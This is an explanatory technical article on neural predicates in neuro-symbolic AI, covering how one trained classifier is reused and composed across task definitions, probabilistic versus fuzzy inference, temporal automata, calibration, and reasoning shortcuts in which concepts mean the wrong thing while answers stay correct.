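# Reusing learned neural predicates across tasks: transfer and stability of meaning

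## What is a neural predicate, and what does it mean to reuse one?

A neural predicate is a trained neural network that predicts whether a named property or relation holds for particular objects, such as whether a door is open or a cup is inside a drawer. It takes raw data, such as an image, a video clip or robot sensor readings, and outputs a truth value or, more often, a probability. Written rules refer to this output by name, so any number of rules can use the same network. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, build robot planners, question-answering systems and driving systems this way. When a predicate trained for one task is reused in the rules of another, its outputs may not stay accurate, and they may not mean what its name suggests.

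### Predicates, atoms and grounding

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. Some predicates, like open, take one object. Others, like inside, take two, and the order matters: inside(cup, drawer) doesn't mean the same as inside(drawer, cup). A predicate together with particular objects is an atom. The atom inside(cup, drawer) is either true or false in any given scene, but inside on its own is neither. The predicates available for writing task definitions make up the vocabulary. For example, the vocabulary of *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, includes ontop, stained and cooked.

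Nothing so far connects the word "inside" to any actual drawer. A computer would handle the rules just as well if the symbol were "p17". Grounding is the link between a symbol and the things in the world that make it true. In 1990, Stevan Harnad named the difficulty of supplying this link the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his example of someone who knows no Chinese using a Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. A longer written definition of "inside" would not help because, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out, text is ungrounded in the same way. Harnad suggested combining symbols with neural networks.

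Something has to examine the scene to decide whether a predicate holds. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, calls this an evaluator. The predicate's name and arguments specify a condition, and the evaluator connects that condition to geometry or sensor data. In a simulator, the evaluator can be ordinary code. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected definitions of 1,000 everyday activities from laypeople. Their simulator can decide whether food is cooked because it tracks the food's temperature. In a real kitchen, that temperature isn't directly available, so a network has to work from pixels.

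*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "neural predicate" for a network that supplies the probabilities of atoms in a logic program. It builds on the fact that every atom in a probabilistic logic carries a probability, which can come from a network if the network's output makes sense as a probability. The program's rules use that probability and have no access to the network's weights.

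Two made-up predicates illustrate the idea. The first, inside(object, container), takes a still image with one region marked as the object and another as the container, and might output 0.94. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) treats relations this way, as classifiers over pairs of objects. The second, walk_cross(person, road), means "a person walks across a road" and needs a video clip, because a single frame of someone in the middle of the road could show them crossing it, walking along it or waiting for a taxi. The need for video is a practical limit in current systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains predicates that judge single images and leaves predicates about motion to future work.

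Both names also leave some cases undecided, though a network has to classify them one way or the other. If a spoon is in a cup and the cup is in a cupboard, is the spoon inside the cupboard? In *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring household tasks, it isn't, because only the immediate container counts, and the spoon moves with the cup. Another designer could reasonably decide that it is. Similarly, the name walk_cross doesn't specify whether a person who turns back halfway satisfies the predicate. People decide such cases either in a written convention or, without noticing, through the labels they give the training examples.

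### Three tasks that share one predicate

A task definition is the rules, goal or reward that state a task in terms of predicates. Here are three for a household robot, in a loose notation:

```
cups_stored     if   for every cup c:  inside(c, cupboard)
                     and not open(cupboard)

lunch_packed    if   inside(sandwich, lunchbox)
                     and inside(apple, lunchbox)

washer_emptied  if   for every garment g:  not inside(g, washer)
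```

A person chose the objects and wrote the "and", the "not" and the "for every" by hand. Training supplies the judgements behind inside and open, along with whatever network first finds the cups and garments in the image. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call the learned part the concept extractor and the reasoning part the inference layer. They define a concept as a human-named variable that a network predicts from raw input and that rules use, so the output of a neural predicate is a concept. Ye and colleagues make the same division for robot safety. Their system learns only the predicates, and domain experts write the rules, on the view that the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe.

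The original example in *DeepProbLog* has the same structure. The written rule defines the sum of two images as the sum of the digits they show, and the learned predicate, digit, maps an image of a handwritten digit to a number. Manhaeve and colleagues trained it on pairs of images labelled only with their sum, so no single image had a label. The trained network then handled numbers of several digits without further training, and they concluded that it "can then be reused for arbitrary tasks involving digits". "Arbitrary" is a strong word for this result, because adding longer numbers requires the same judgement on the same kind of image and is about the easiest new task one could choose.

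### What reuse is supposed to save

The most obvious saving from reusing a predicate is in labeling. Ye and colleagues note that training every predicate classifier independently requires an explicit label for every predicate in every scene. In a kitchen with twenty objects and five containers, `inside` alone yields a hundred atoms to label per image. Once those labels have trained a good classifier for `inside`, `washer_emptied` should need only a one-line definition and no new labels.

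Reuse can also save training time. Mao and colleagues argue that a monolithic network usually needs all its parameters retuned to take in a new concept, whereas a system with separate concepts can add or adjust one at a time. Their Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which uses separate concepts to answer questions about images, reached 98.9% accuracy on the CLEVR question-answering dataset after training on a tenth of the data. That is good evidence that separate concepts can be learned from little data, but weaker evidence about reuse, since the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. Mendez and Eaton (2022), in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, also observe that a small stock of components can serve a combinatorially large number of tasks. For example, ten atoms allow about 59,000 different goals, because a goal can require each atom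 to be true, require it to be false or leave it out.

Someone who has thoroughly tested the predicate *inside* would also like to rely on that test in every later task. The same hope underlies formal verification, where a designer might prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. That proof concerns the concept *pedestrian*, and if the network behind the concept responds to something else, the proof covers that instead. More generally, Quartey notes that a plan that is correct by construction is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its model of the robot's actions.

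Mendez and Eaton add a caution that applies to all of these savings. One task seldom provides enough data to learn a component that will be useful in many later tasks, and whoever trains the component does not yet know what those tasks will require.

### Three kinds of reuse

People use the word "reuse" for situations that put quite different demands on a network.

In the mildest case, only the rules change. The kitchen, camera and network stay the same, and someone writes a new definition using the same vocabulary, such as cupboard_emptied in place of cups_stored. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) applies this idea to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The model predicts reward, the score the agent tries to maximise, only through named symbolic properties. A user can therefore swap in any other reward function over those properties,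 whereas a conventional model would have to learn a new reward predictor. The method assumes that the environment works the same way in every task.

Alternatively, the objects or scenes change. Mendez and Eaton describe a service robot that has learned to recognise plates in one kitchen and then moves to another kitchen with different plates. The rule and the predicate's name stay the same, but the pixels are new. Ye and colleagues test for this separately, distinguishing object-level generalisation, where a predicate is applied to objects that were not in its training data, from task-level generalisation, where a predicate learned in one task is used in another that needs the same concept. In practice the two often occur together. Going from cups_stored to washer_emptied changes the rule, but it also means that a network that learned inside from wooden cupboards must apply it to a steel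 drum behind a glass door, which was not in its training data.

The network may also keep learning as new tasks arrive, which changes its weights. In continual learning, forward transfer means that old knowledge speeds up learning the new task. Catastrophic forgetting means that the new training ruins performance on the old task, and backward transfer means that it improves that performance. If a developer trains `inside` further so that it copes with the washing machine, `cups_stored` receives different numbers even though nobody has edited it. The alternative is a frozen module, a network whose weights no longer change when other tasks use it. Freezing prevents forgetting but also preserves any faults the network has.

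### Accuracy and meaning

The claim that a predicate "transfers" can mean that its outputs are correct in the new task. It can also mean that its outputs track the condition the predicate is named for, so that they would change if that condition changed and stay the same if only something else did.

Suppose every cup in the training kitchen is either inside the cupboard or on the table. A network that has learned to detect "not on the table" will score perfectly on "inside". It will also score perfectly in any new task where every cup is in one of those two places, so a high score there is little evidence that it learned "inside". It first fails when a cup stands on the windowsill, which it classifies as inside. Accuracy in a new task is evidence of what the network learned only to the extent that the task includes cases like this, where the intended predicate and other predicates that fit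 the training data differ in truth value.

Conversely, a network may track containment faithfully and still err often because the cupboard is dark or the camera is poor. Some errors originate outside the predicate. Ye and colleagues' system depends on a general-purpose object detector, and when the detector misses an object, the rules get no information about it. Quartey warns that failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book, yet planners commonly treat any fact absent from their list as false. Under that convention, if the detector misses a black sock in the washer, washer_emptied is judged true and the job is counted as finished.

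Users tend to conflate the two claims because of where the names come from. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol means what the programmer's definitions make it mean. Marconato and colleagues argue that researchers and practitioners expect the same of trained concepts, where nothing guarantees it. A neural predicate's name is a label that a person attached to one output of a network, and what that output responds to depends on the training.

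### How a reused predicate goes wrong

Sometimes a predicate has the wrong meaning from the start, but the error doesn't affect the answers on the original task. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still chooses the right action every time, because the rule treats the two alike. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. The same network, with unchanged weights, now sends the car towards a person. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning a solution that gets the training task's answers right with concepts that do not mean what their names say.

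In other cases, the predicate's meaning was right until later training changed it. Suppose *inside* works well on cupboards, and a developer then trains it further on photographs of open lunchboxes taken from above, where a rim surrounds whatever is inside. The network comes to rely on the rim and starts classifying cups on a tray as inside the tray. This is meaning drift, and results on the lunchbox task don't reveal it because accuracy there has gone up.

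The network can also stay the same while the new context calls for a different test under the same word. In a driver-assistance system, walk_cross should be true as soon as someone steps off the kerb, clearly intending to cross, but in a survey of how many people cross a street, it should be true only of those who reach the other side. A network trained for the survey would be correct by the survey's standard but dangerous in the car. Spatial words often have this problem. "Left of", as Quartey notes, can refer to the observer's viewpoint or to an object's own orientation, and accuracy on one reading does not help with the other.

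These problems need different remedies. Correcting a meaning that was wrong from the start requires training data that distinguishes between the competing interpretations. Preventing drift requires protecting what the network has already learned. A word that covers two tests needs to be split into two predicates or given an extra argument that specifies which test applies. More training under the single name would only blur the difference between the tests.

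Whatever its cause, a fault in a shared predicate affects every task definition that contains it, though the effects can differ. Suppose the inside predicate misses dark objects. In cups_stored, the robot puts a black mug away and never registers success. In washer_emptied, the "not" reverses the effect, and the robot reports that the drum is empty while dark socks are still in it. Three separately trained networks might each have their own faults, but they would be less likely to fail on the same object at the same moment, and a disagreement between them could serve as a warning. Rules that share one network provide no such warning, because they all receive the same wrong number. Sharing also means that once someone has traced the fault to the inside predicate, one correction fixes it in all three tasks, provided that the retraining does not introduce a new fault.

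## How is one trained predicate composed into many task definitions?

In a kitchen with one cup, suppose the networks output 0.9 for inside(cup, cupboard) and 0.2 for open(cupboard) from one camera image. The definition of cups_stored requires the first atom to be true and the second to be false, so a system has to combine the two numbers into one value for cups_stored. DeepProbLog does this with probability theory. Other systems use arithmetic that takes less computation but sometimes gives a different answer.

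### Adding up possible worlds

Two atoms can be true or false in four combinations, called possible worlds. A probability of 0.2 for "open" means a probability of 0.8 for "closed". If the two atoms are independent, the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of their values in that world.

| Cup inside | Cupboard closed | Probability | cups_stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | true |
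| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | false |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | false |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | false |

The definition holds only in the first world, so its probability is 0.72. A second definition, needs_tidying, is true when the cup is out or the cupboard is open. It holds in the other three worlds, so its probability is 0.28. The networks ran only once and needed no retraining, because a new definition over the same atoms changes only which worlds' probabilities the system adds up.

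Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, give the general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, \beta(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here x is the image, c assigns true or false to every atom, and β is the program of rules that maps c to an answer y. Most systems also assume that the atoms are independent given the image, so p(c | x) is the product of the separate network outputs, as in the table.

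Ten atoms give 1,024 worlds, so DeepProbLog avoids listing them. Given a query such as "are the cups stored?", it first writes out the rules for the objects involved, running the network whenever it reaches a neural atom. It rewrites the result as one logical formula and compiles it into a circuit. Then it evaluates the circuit from the bottom up, multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or". Compilation makes the alternatives at each "or" mutually exclusive, so the addition never counts a world twice.

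Compilation can be very slow, because the underlying counting problem has no known efficient algorithm. But Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024) point out in *NeSyA* that most of the computation happens on the first use. Once the circuit exists, evaluating it for another image takes time proportional to the circuit's size. A new task definition therefore needs a new circuit, but it can keep the old network.

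### Training through the rules

A circuit made of additions and multiplications is easy to differentiate. For `cups_stored`, the answer is the product of the two probabilities, so its derivative is 0.8 with respect to `inside` and 0.9 with respect to `closed`. Manhaeve and colleagues compute such derivatives in the same pass as the probabilities, then use them to train the networks by ordinary backpropagation. This makes it possible to train `inside` using only labels for whether the cups are stored.

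Suppose the label for this image is "not stored". The usual loss is −log 0.28, and its slope is about 2.9 with respect to "inside" and 3.2 with respect to "closed". Training therefore lowers both outputs, "closed" slightly more strongly, even if the cupboard is shut and only the cup is missing. The label alone can't distinguish these cases, so training needs other images, such as ones in which a clearly shut cupboard appears with the label "stored" in some and "not stored" in others.

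The rule also affects how much a predicate learns from each example. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game that a player wins if a ball is red or at least one of two coins shows heads. If the network predicts heads with probability 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the ball is red with probability 0.5, the probability of winning is 0.96. The derivative of this probability is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability of heads but only 0.05 with respect to the second's, because the second coin matters only if the first shows tails and the ball is not red. A win therefore provides very little training signal about the second coin.

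None of this applies when the predicate has its own labels. The loss for `inside` then depends on the predicate's output and on whether the cup really is inside, not on the state of the cupboard door or the rule someone plans to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares three current programming systems on this point. One of them, DeepProbLog, attaches a single loss to the final answer of the whole program. Another, the Python framework DomiKnowS, lets a developer attach a loss to every concept that has labels and train them all together with the task. Someone who plans to reuse a predicate has good reason to prefer concept-level losses, even with only a few concept labels, because training from answers alone constrains the predicate only as far as one rule requires.

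Answer-level training can still improve the predicates themselves. Li (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, fine-tuned three video models with this kind of weak supervision, and their recall on individual properties and relations rose. Recall is better evidence of this improvement than task accuracy because it measures the predicates directly.

### Cheaper arithmetic

Fuzzy logic treats 0.9 as a degree of truth and applies a fixed operation at each connective, without using possible worlds. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) studies three versions. For "and", the product version multiplies the two values, the Gödel version takes the minimum, and the Łukasiewicz version adds them and subtracts 1, with a floor of zero. The table applies each to the kitchen, with "inside" at 0.9 and "closed" at 0.8.

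| Formula | Exact, independent atoms | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside and closed | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| inside and inside | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| inside and not inside | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| two cups, each "inside and closed" | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The product rule differs from exact inference in the second row. The product rule multiplies 0.9 by 0.9 because it uses only the two numbers, not the fact that they came from the same atom. Exact inference adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the cup is inside, and the total is still 0.9.

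Reusing definitions can repeat an atom, as in "inside and inside", but less visibly. In the last row, a definition for each cup mentions the cupboard door, and a third definition requires both. Exact inference counts the door once (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The product rule counts it twice, which gives a probability 13 percentage points too low. This error grows as more definitions share an atom, which is a problem for a method whose main advantage is sharing atoms.

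Taking the minimum avoids the repetition problem, but the result depends only on the atom with the lowest value, so only that atom receives a gradient when the minimum is used in training.

The wording of a rule can also change its score. Andreoni and colleagues show that under the product and Łukasiewicz versions, some formulas that are equivalent in classical logic receive different values. One of their examples requires a condition to stay true up to and including the moment when a second becomes true. Under the product version, two standard ways of writing this rule give scores of 0.51 and 0.63 on the same two-step sequence. Two engineers could therefore define the same task from the same vocabulary and get different results. Under the minimum version, all the equivalences Andreoni and colleagues examined still hold.

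*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) presents a single weighted sum that covers both families. It gives probabilities when computed with addition and multiplication, and a fuzzy value when maximum and minimum replace them. Scallop, the language Li describes, is designed to let developers switch the arithmetic without changing the rules.

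As a compromise, Scallop can also keep only the k most likely proofs of each fact. If two facts have three proofs each, their conjunction has nine candidate proofs, and with k set to 3 the system discards six. Sinha and colleagues credit this shortcut for much of Scallop's speed advantage over DeepProbLog, but it can underestimate probabilities. If one cup is inside with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the probability that at least one is inside is 0.98, but a system that keeps only one proof computes 0.9.

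### Composing over time

The predicate walk_cross(person, road) can be one network that takes a whole video clip, or it can combine simpler predicates that each take a single frame, such as on_road(person) and far_side(person), with a rule about their order. Linear temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". For driver assistance, "eventually on_road" might be enough. A survey of people who complete the crossing needs "eventually on_road, and after that eventually far_side".

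A developer can turn the survey formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that is in one state at a time:

```
waiting      ->  on the road   if on_road(person)
on the road  ->  across        if far_side(person)
otherwise        stay in the same state
```

The clip counts as a crossing if the machine ends in the state "across". Since the networks output probabilities, the system keeps a probability for each state and updates all three at every frame. With made-up outputs for three frames, the update goes like this:

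| Frame | on_road | far_side | Waiting | On the road | Across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

In frame 2, for instance, "across" receives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. NeSyA, a system by Manginas and colleagues, uses this method. The update is differentiable, so they can train the frame-level network from one label per sequence. It is also much faster than compiling a general logic program for every sequence, as DeepProbLog does. On their simplest pattern, with a single sequence of 15 steps, one training update took DeepProbLog 140 seconds and NeSyA 0.02 seconds.

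The method multiplies probabilities across frames as if the frames were independent, which is a poor assumption for video because consecutive frames are often nearly identical. Suppose a pedestrian stands still on the kerb and the network outputs 0.1 for on_road in every frame. After 30 frames, about a second of video, the probability that the machine has left "waiting" is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. A fuzzy "eventually" that takes the maximum over frames would still be at 0.1.

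Experiments comparing exact and fuzzy composition over time have had mixed results so far. Manginas and colleagues tested NeSyA against FuzzyA, an earlier system that runs product-style fuzzy logic through an automaton, on classifying sequences of synthetic driving images in which emojis stand for facts such as "tired" or "fast". On the hardest pattern with 30 steps, NeSyA reached 97% accuracy and FuzzyA 50%, which is no better than guessing. But Andreoni and colleagues report that fuzzy logic can match and sometimes beat the best probabilistic method when the system evaluates the formula directly instead of building an automaton, and that the choice among the three fuzzy versions makes a significant difference. FuzzyA's failure therefore seems to be due more to its design than to fuzzy composition in general. Direct evaluation also scales better, since an automaton can grow doubly exponentially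 with the length of the formula in the worst case.

There is less evidence from real video. For CAVIAR, a set of recordings of people meeting and moving about together, Manginas and colleagues combined a three-state automaton with a network that recognizes low-level activities such as walking. The combined system's best test F1 score was 0.85, against 0.78 for a Transformer-based model with ten times as many parameters. There were only three test sequences, and the scores varied widely between runs. The researchers also replaced the human event labels with labels generated by the automaton, so the experiment doesn't test whether the automaton's rule is right.

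### Goals and rewards

The composed definition, used so far as a question about an image or a clip, can also serve as a planner's goal. The planner searches for a sequence of actions after which cups_stored would be true, so it needs to know which atoms each action changes. For example, closing the cupboard makes open(cupboard) false. The neural predicates describe the starting scene and check the result. Classical planners need each atom to be either true or false, so someone has to pick a probability threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 on each atom, the cup in the opening example counts as inside and the cupboard as closed, so the planner treats the goal as achieved even though there is a 28% chance that it is not.

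In reinforcement learning, the definition becomes a reward. The reward can be the probability of cups_stored at each moment, or it can be given when an automaton reaches its final state, which allows for tasks with an order, such as putting the cup away and then closing the door. Manginas and colleagues suggest NeSyA for this but leave it to future work. A reward is probably the most demanding use of a predicate, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the output of `inside`, including holding the cup at an angle that makes the network wrongly classify it as inside. The network therefore has to be right about scenes that are missing from its training data.

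### What composition demands of a module

A network that is right 95% of the time may not be accurate enough to reuse in a task that involves many objects. If ten cups each have a 0.95 probability of being inside, and the atoms are independent, the probability that all ten are inside is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With fourteen cups it drops below one half. To get back to 0.95 for ten cups, each atom needs a probability of about 0.995. Manhaeve and colleagues found somewhat lower accuracy when they moved their digit network from single digits to longer numbers, which they attributed to compounding errors. A threshold that suits cups_stored in a small kitchen may therefore fail in a large one, even though the predicate has not changed.

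The figure of 0.60 assumes that the errors are independent. If they all have one cause, such as a dark cupboard, the ten atoms tend to be right or wrong together, and the probability that all are right can be as high as 0.95. It can be as low as 0.50 if the errors never coincide. The minimum and Łukasiewicz rules give these two values for ten atoms at 0.95, so they can serve as upper and lower bounds when we don't know how the errors are related.

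Assuming that atoms are independent can also give probability to impossible worlds. Suppose a mug is out of sight and is either in the cupboard or in the dishwasher, with equal probability. Each atom gets 0.5, so treating them as independent gives a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Van Krieken and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars whose view is partly blocked. They argue that when an image leaves facts uncertain, the true distribution generally contains dependencies that independent outputs cannot express. DeepProbLog and Scallop both assume independence by default.

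Their experiment shows that treating the outputs as independent causes trouble even when every image is clear. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones, labelled only by whether the two digits differed. All 20 runs learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them called every zero a one and every one a zero. The labels fit both readings equally well, so for an unequal pair the network should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a 50% chance each. Independent outputs can't express this. If each digit gets 0.5, all four combinations get 0.25, and the network gives only a 50% chance that the digits differ.

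Van Krieken and colleagues did obtain the honest output from a network that takes both images at once and outputs a probability for each of the four combinations, trained with a suitable loss. But this network is hard to reuse, because it is no longer a digit predicate and doesn't fit into a rule about one digit or three. They also mention that the predicate could stay separate if the source of the dependence were added to the program as an extra uncertain fact. In the kitchen, this fact could be "the cupboard is dark", and the reliability of every `inside` atom would depend on it. Someone has to think of that fact first, and they note that benchmark programs don't include such additions in practice. How much the assumption matters in typical applications is still disputed. Faronius and Dos Martires questioned the earlier results against it, and van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem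 used in that critique contained no reasoning shortcuts.

Composition also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about nine in ten of the atoms scored 0.9 are true. A classifier used alone only has to put its output on the right side of a threshold, but a rule uses the probability itself in its calculation. If a network outputs 0.99 for each of ten independent atoms but is right only 90% of the time, the computed probability that all ten are true is 0.90, when the true figure is 0.35.

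A network can be well calibrated in one task and badly calibrated in the next without any change in what it detects. Suppose `inside` is calibrated in a kitchen where half the cups are in the cupboard. An output of 0.9 then means that the image is nine times as likely if the cup is inside as if it isn't. In a kitchen where only one cup in ten is inside, the network still outputs 0.9 for the same image, but the probability that the cup is inside is only 0.5.

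No one seems to have measured this effect directly for neural predicates, but a related result exists for language models. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that accepts the opening stretch of a model's reasoning, using a threshold set to keep the risk that an accepted stretch contains an error at or below 5%. When the threshold was set on arithmetic problems and applied to the word problems of GSM8K, the measured risk was 14.8%. In the opposite direction it was 5.1%, so the increase in risk depends on which task is used to set the threshold. The paper's remedy is to recalibrate on representative examples from the new task, which requires collecting some labels.

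Good calibration of the final answers doesn't show that the symbols are well grounded either. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) reports a leaf-identification task in which calibration improved as the system kept more proofs, while the symbols remained poorly grounded. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf calibrate the concepts directly. Their method finds every relabelling of the concepts that leaves the task's answers unchanged, such as swapping zeros and ones, and averages the network's output over all of them. This doesn't change the accuracy of the answers, and on handwritten-digit tasks with known shortcuts it gave better-calibrated concept probabilities than an ensemble of networks. But the relabellings depend on the task's rules, so a developer who uses the same predicate under new rules has to find them again.

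## Why can a predicate solve its task and still mean the wrong thing?

Training on a task's answers penalises a wrong concept only when it leads to a wrong answer. More training on the same task will therefore not correct a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts still produce right answers.

### Relabellings that preserve every answer

Let c stand for the true values of all the concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let b be the function from concepts to answers that the rules define (β in the earlier formula). A network with wrong concepts in effect applies a relabelling a: where the true combination is c, it outputs a(c). Its answers are still all correct if

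$$b(a(c)) = b(c)$$

for every combination c that occurs in training. The relabelling that changes nothing always satisfies this condition. Any other relabelling that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a way of assigning concept probabilities to images that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true assignment. This excludes networks that are merely undertrained, since their answers could still improve. It includes networks that split probability between two relabellings, so wherever two relabellings fit, infinitely many mixtures of them may also fit. The counts below cover only relabellings that give one definite output for each combination.

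Switching to a different logic doesn't remove these definite shortcuts. Probabilistic and fuzzy systems handle outputs like 0.9 differently, but both follow ordinary logic when every output is 0 or 1. A relabelling that preserves the answers in DeepProbLog therefore preserves them in a fuzzy system too.

### Two sums and two readings

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a very small example in which one network reads handwritten digits and a rule adds them. The training data contain only 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2.

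The network must read 0 as either 0 or 1, since anything larger would make the first sum too big. If it reads 0 as 0, it has to read 1 as 1 and 2 as 2. If it reads 0 as 1, it has to read 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. No other reading fits both sums. Here is what the second reading does to every pair of these digits:

| Digits | True sum | Shortcut's sum | True product | Shortcut's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
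| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The only correct sums are the two from training, and the only correct product is 0 × 1. A developer could test the network on thousands of new images of the training pairs and never see an error.

This network outputs 1 for both 0 and 2, so no rule that uses its output can tell those two digits apart. Renaming the outputs wouldn't fix this, whereas if the network had only swapped 0 and 1, a developer who noticed could swap the names back.

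### A driving rule with 27 readings

The earlier driving rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", leaves much more room for error, even if the training data include every combination of the two concepts. Only one of the four combinations, "neither", means "go", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can report any of them in place of any other. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings, of which one is intended. In general, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview, each answer that M combinations can produce multiplies the number of relabellings by M^M.

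Here are three of the 27:

| In the scene | Intended | Swapped | Always "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| both | both | both | red light |

If an ambulance reuses the two concepts under the earlier emergency rule, which lets it proceed when no pedestrian is present, only the pedestrian concept matters. Of the 27 relabellings, 15 miss a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene, and in such a scene the ambulance drives towards a person. Another eight never miss a pedestrian but indicate one at an empty red light, so the ambulance waits unnecessarily. The remaining four, including the intended one, always give the right action.

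These numbers only count the relabellings that fit the training answers. They are not probabilities, because training doesn't pick a relabelling at random, and some may be much easier for a network to learn than others.

The household task cups_stored has the same problem. With one cup, one combination of inside and open makes it true and three make it false, which again gives 27 relabellings. In one, the network classifies the cup as not inside whenever the cupboard is open. This error never affects cups_stored, but it would mislead a robot looking for a cup in an open cupboard.

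### The 2023 experiments

The 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues was the first to test systematically how often trained networks learn such concepts. It compared three systems: DeepProbLog; Logic Tensor Networks, which use product-style fuzzy logic; and a system that combined the semantic loss, a training penalty for concepts that contradict the rules, with an ordinary neural layer that produced the answers.

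The first experiments left no gaps in the training data. In one task, the network received three bits and the rule computed their parity (whether the number of ones is odd). In the other, the network read two handwritten digits and the rule added them, with all 100 digit pairs present in training. The researchers trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those networks had learned. Every network had learned a shortcut on parity. On addition, 97% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog had learned one, as had 83% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

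These networks processed both digits together, so they could, for example, output "4 and 5" for every pair that adds up to 9. By the study's formula, about 10⁷⁸ relabellings preserve all the sums. The shortcuts disappeared in all three systems when the researchers made the network read each digit separately. In that case the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 determine every digit.

Reading inputs separately doesn't always prevent a predicate from learning the wrong meaning. The networks of van Krieken and colleagues that read zeros as ones and ones as zeros also read each digit separately, but this mistake never changes whether two digits differ. With three bits, it would reverse the parity, so the answers would be wrong.

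Marconato and colleagues then kept the separate reading but left gaps in the data. In one task, training included only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, and no pair mixed an even digit with an odd one. Another task used only three pairs, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and the answer was their sum, their product or both. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is for the answers and the second is for the concepts.

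| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 16 pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums of three pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products of three pairs | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products together | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so a concept score near zero means these networks had learned a consistent but wrong reading. In the 16-pair task, the DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks runs with the best answer scores used only three values for all ten digits. One reading that would work is to call 0, 1, 5 and 6 "three", call 2, 3, 7 and 8 "five", and call 4 and 9 "seven". No digit has its correct value, but 4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5, which is still 12, and every other training sum comes out right too. The paper's appendix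 counts 49 readings that fit these sums, but solving its equations gives 36, six for the even digits times six for the odd ones.

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks have low concept scores in the table, but they also got some of the answers wrong on the sums of three pairs, so part of their failure is ordinary undertraining. The semantic loss result is clearer evidence of a shortcut, because its answers were nearly perfect and none of its concepts were correct.

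In the product task, the digit 2 appears only in 0 × 2, so the network can classify it as any digit and still get the correct product, 0. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks never classify it correctly, despite their fairly high average concept scores. Training on sums and products together fixed the concepts in all three systems.

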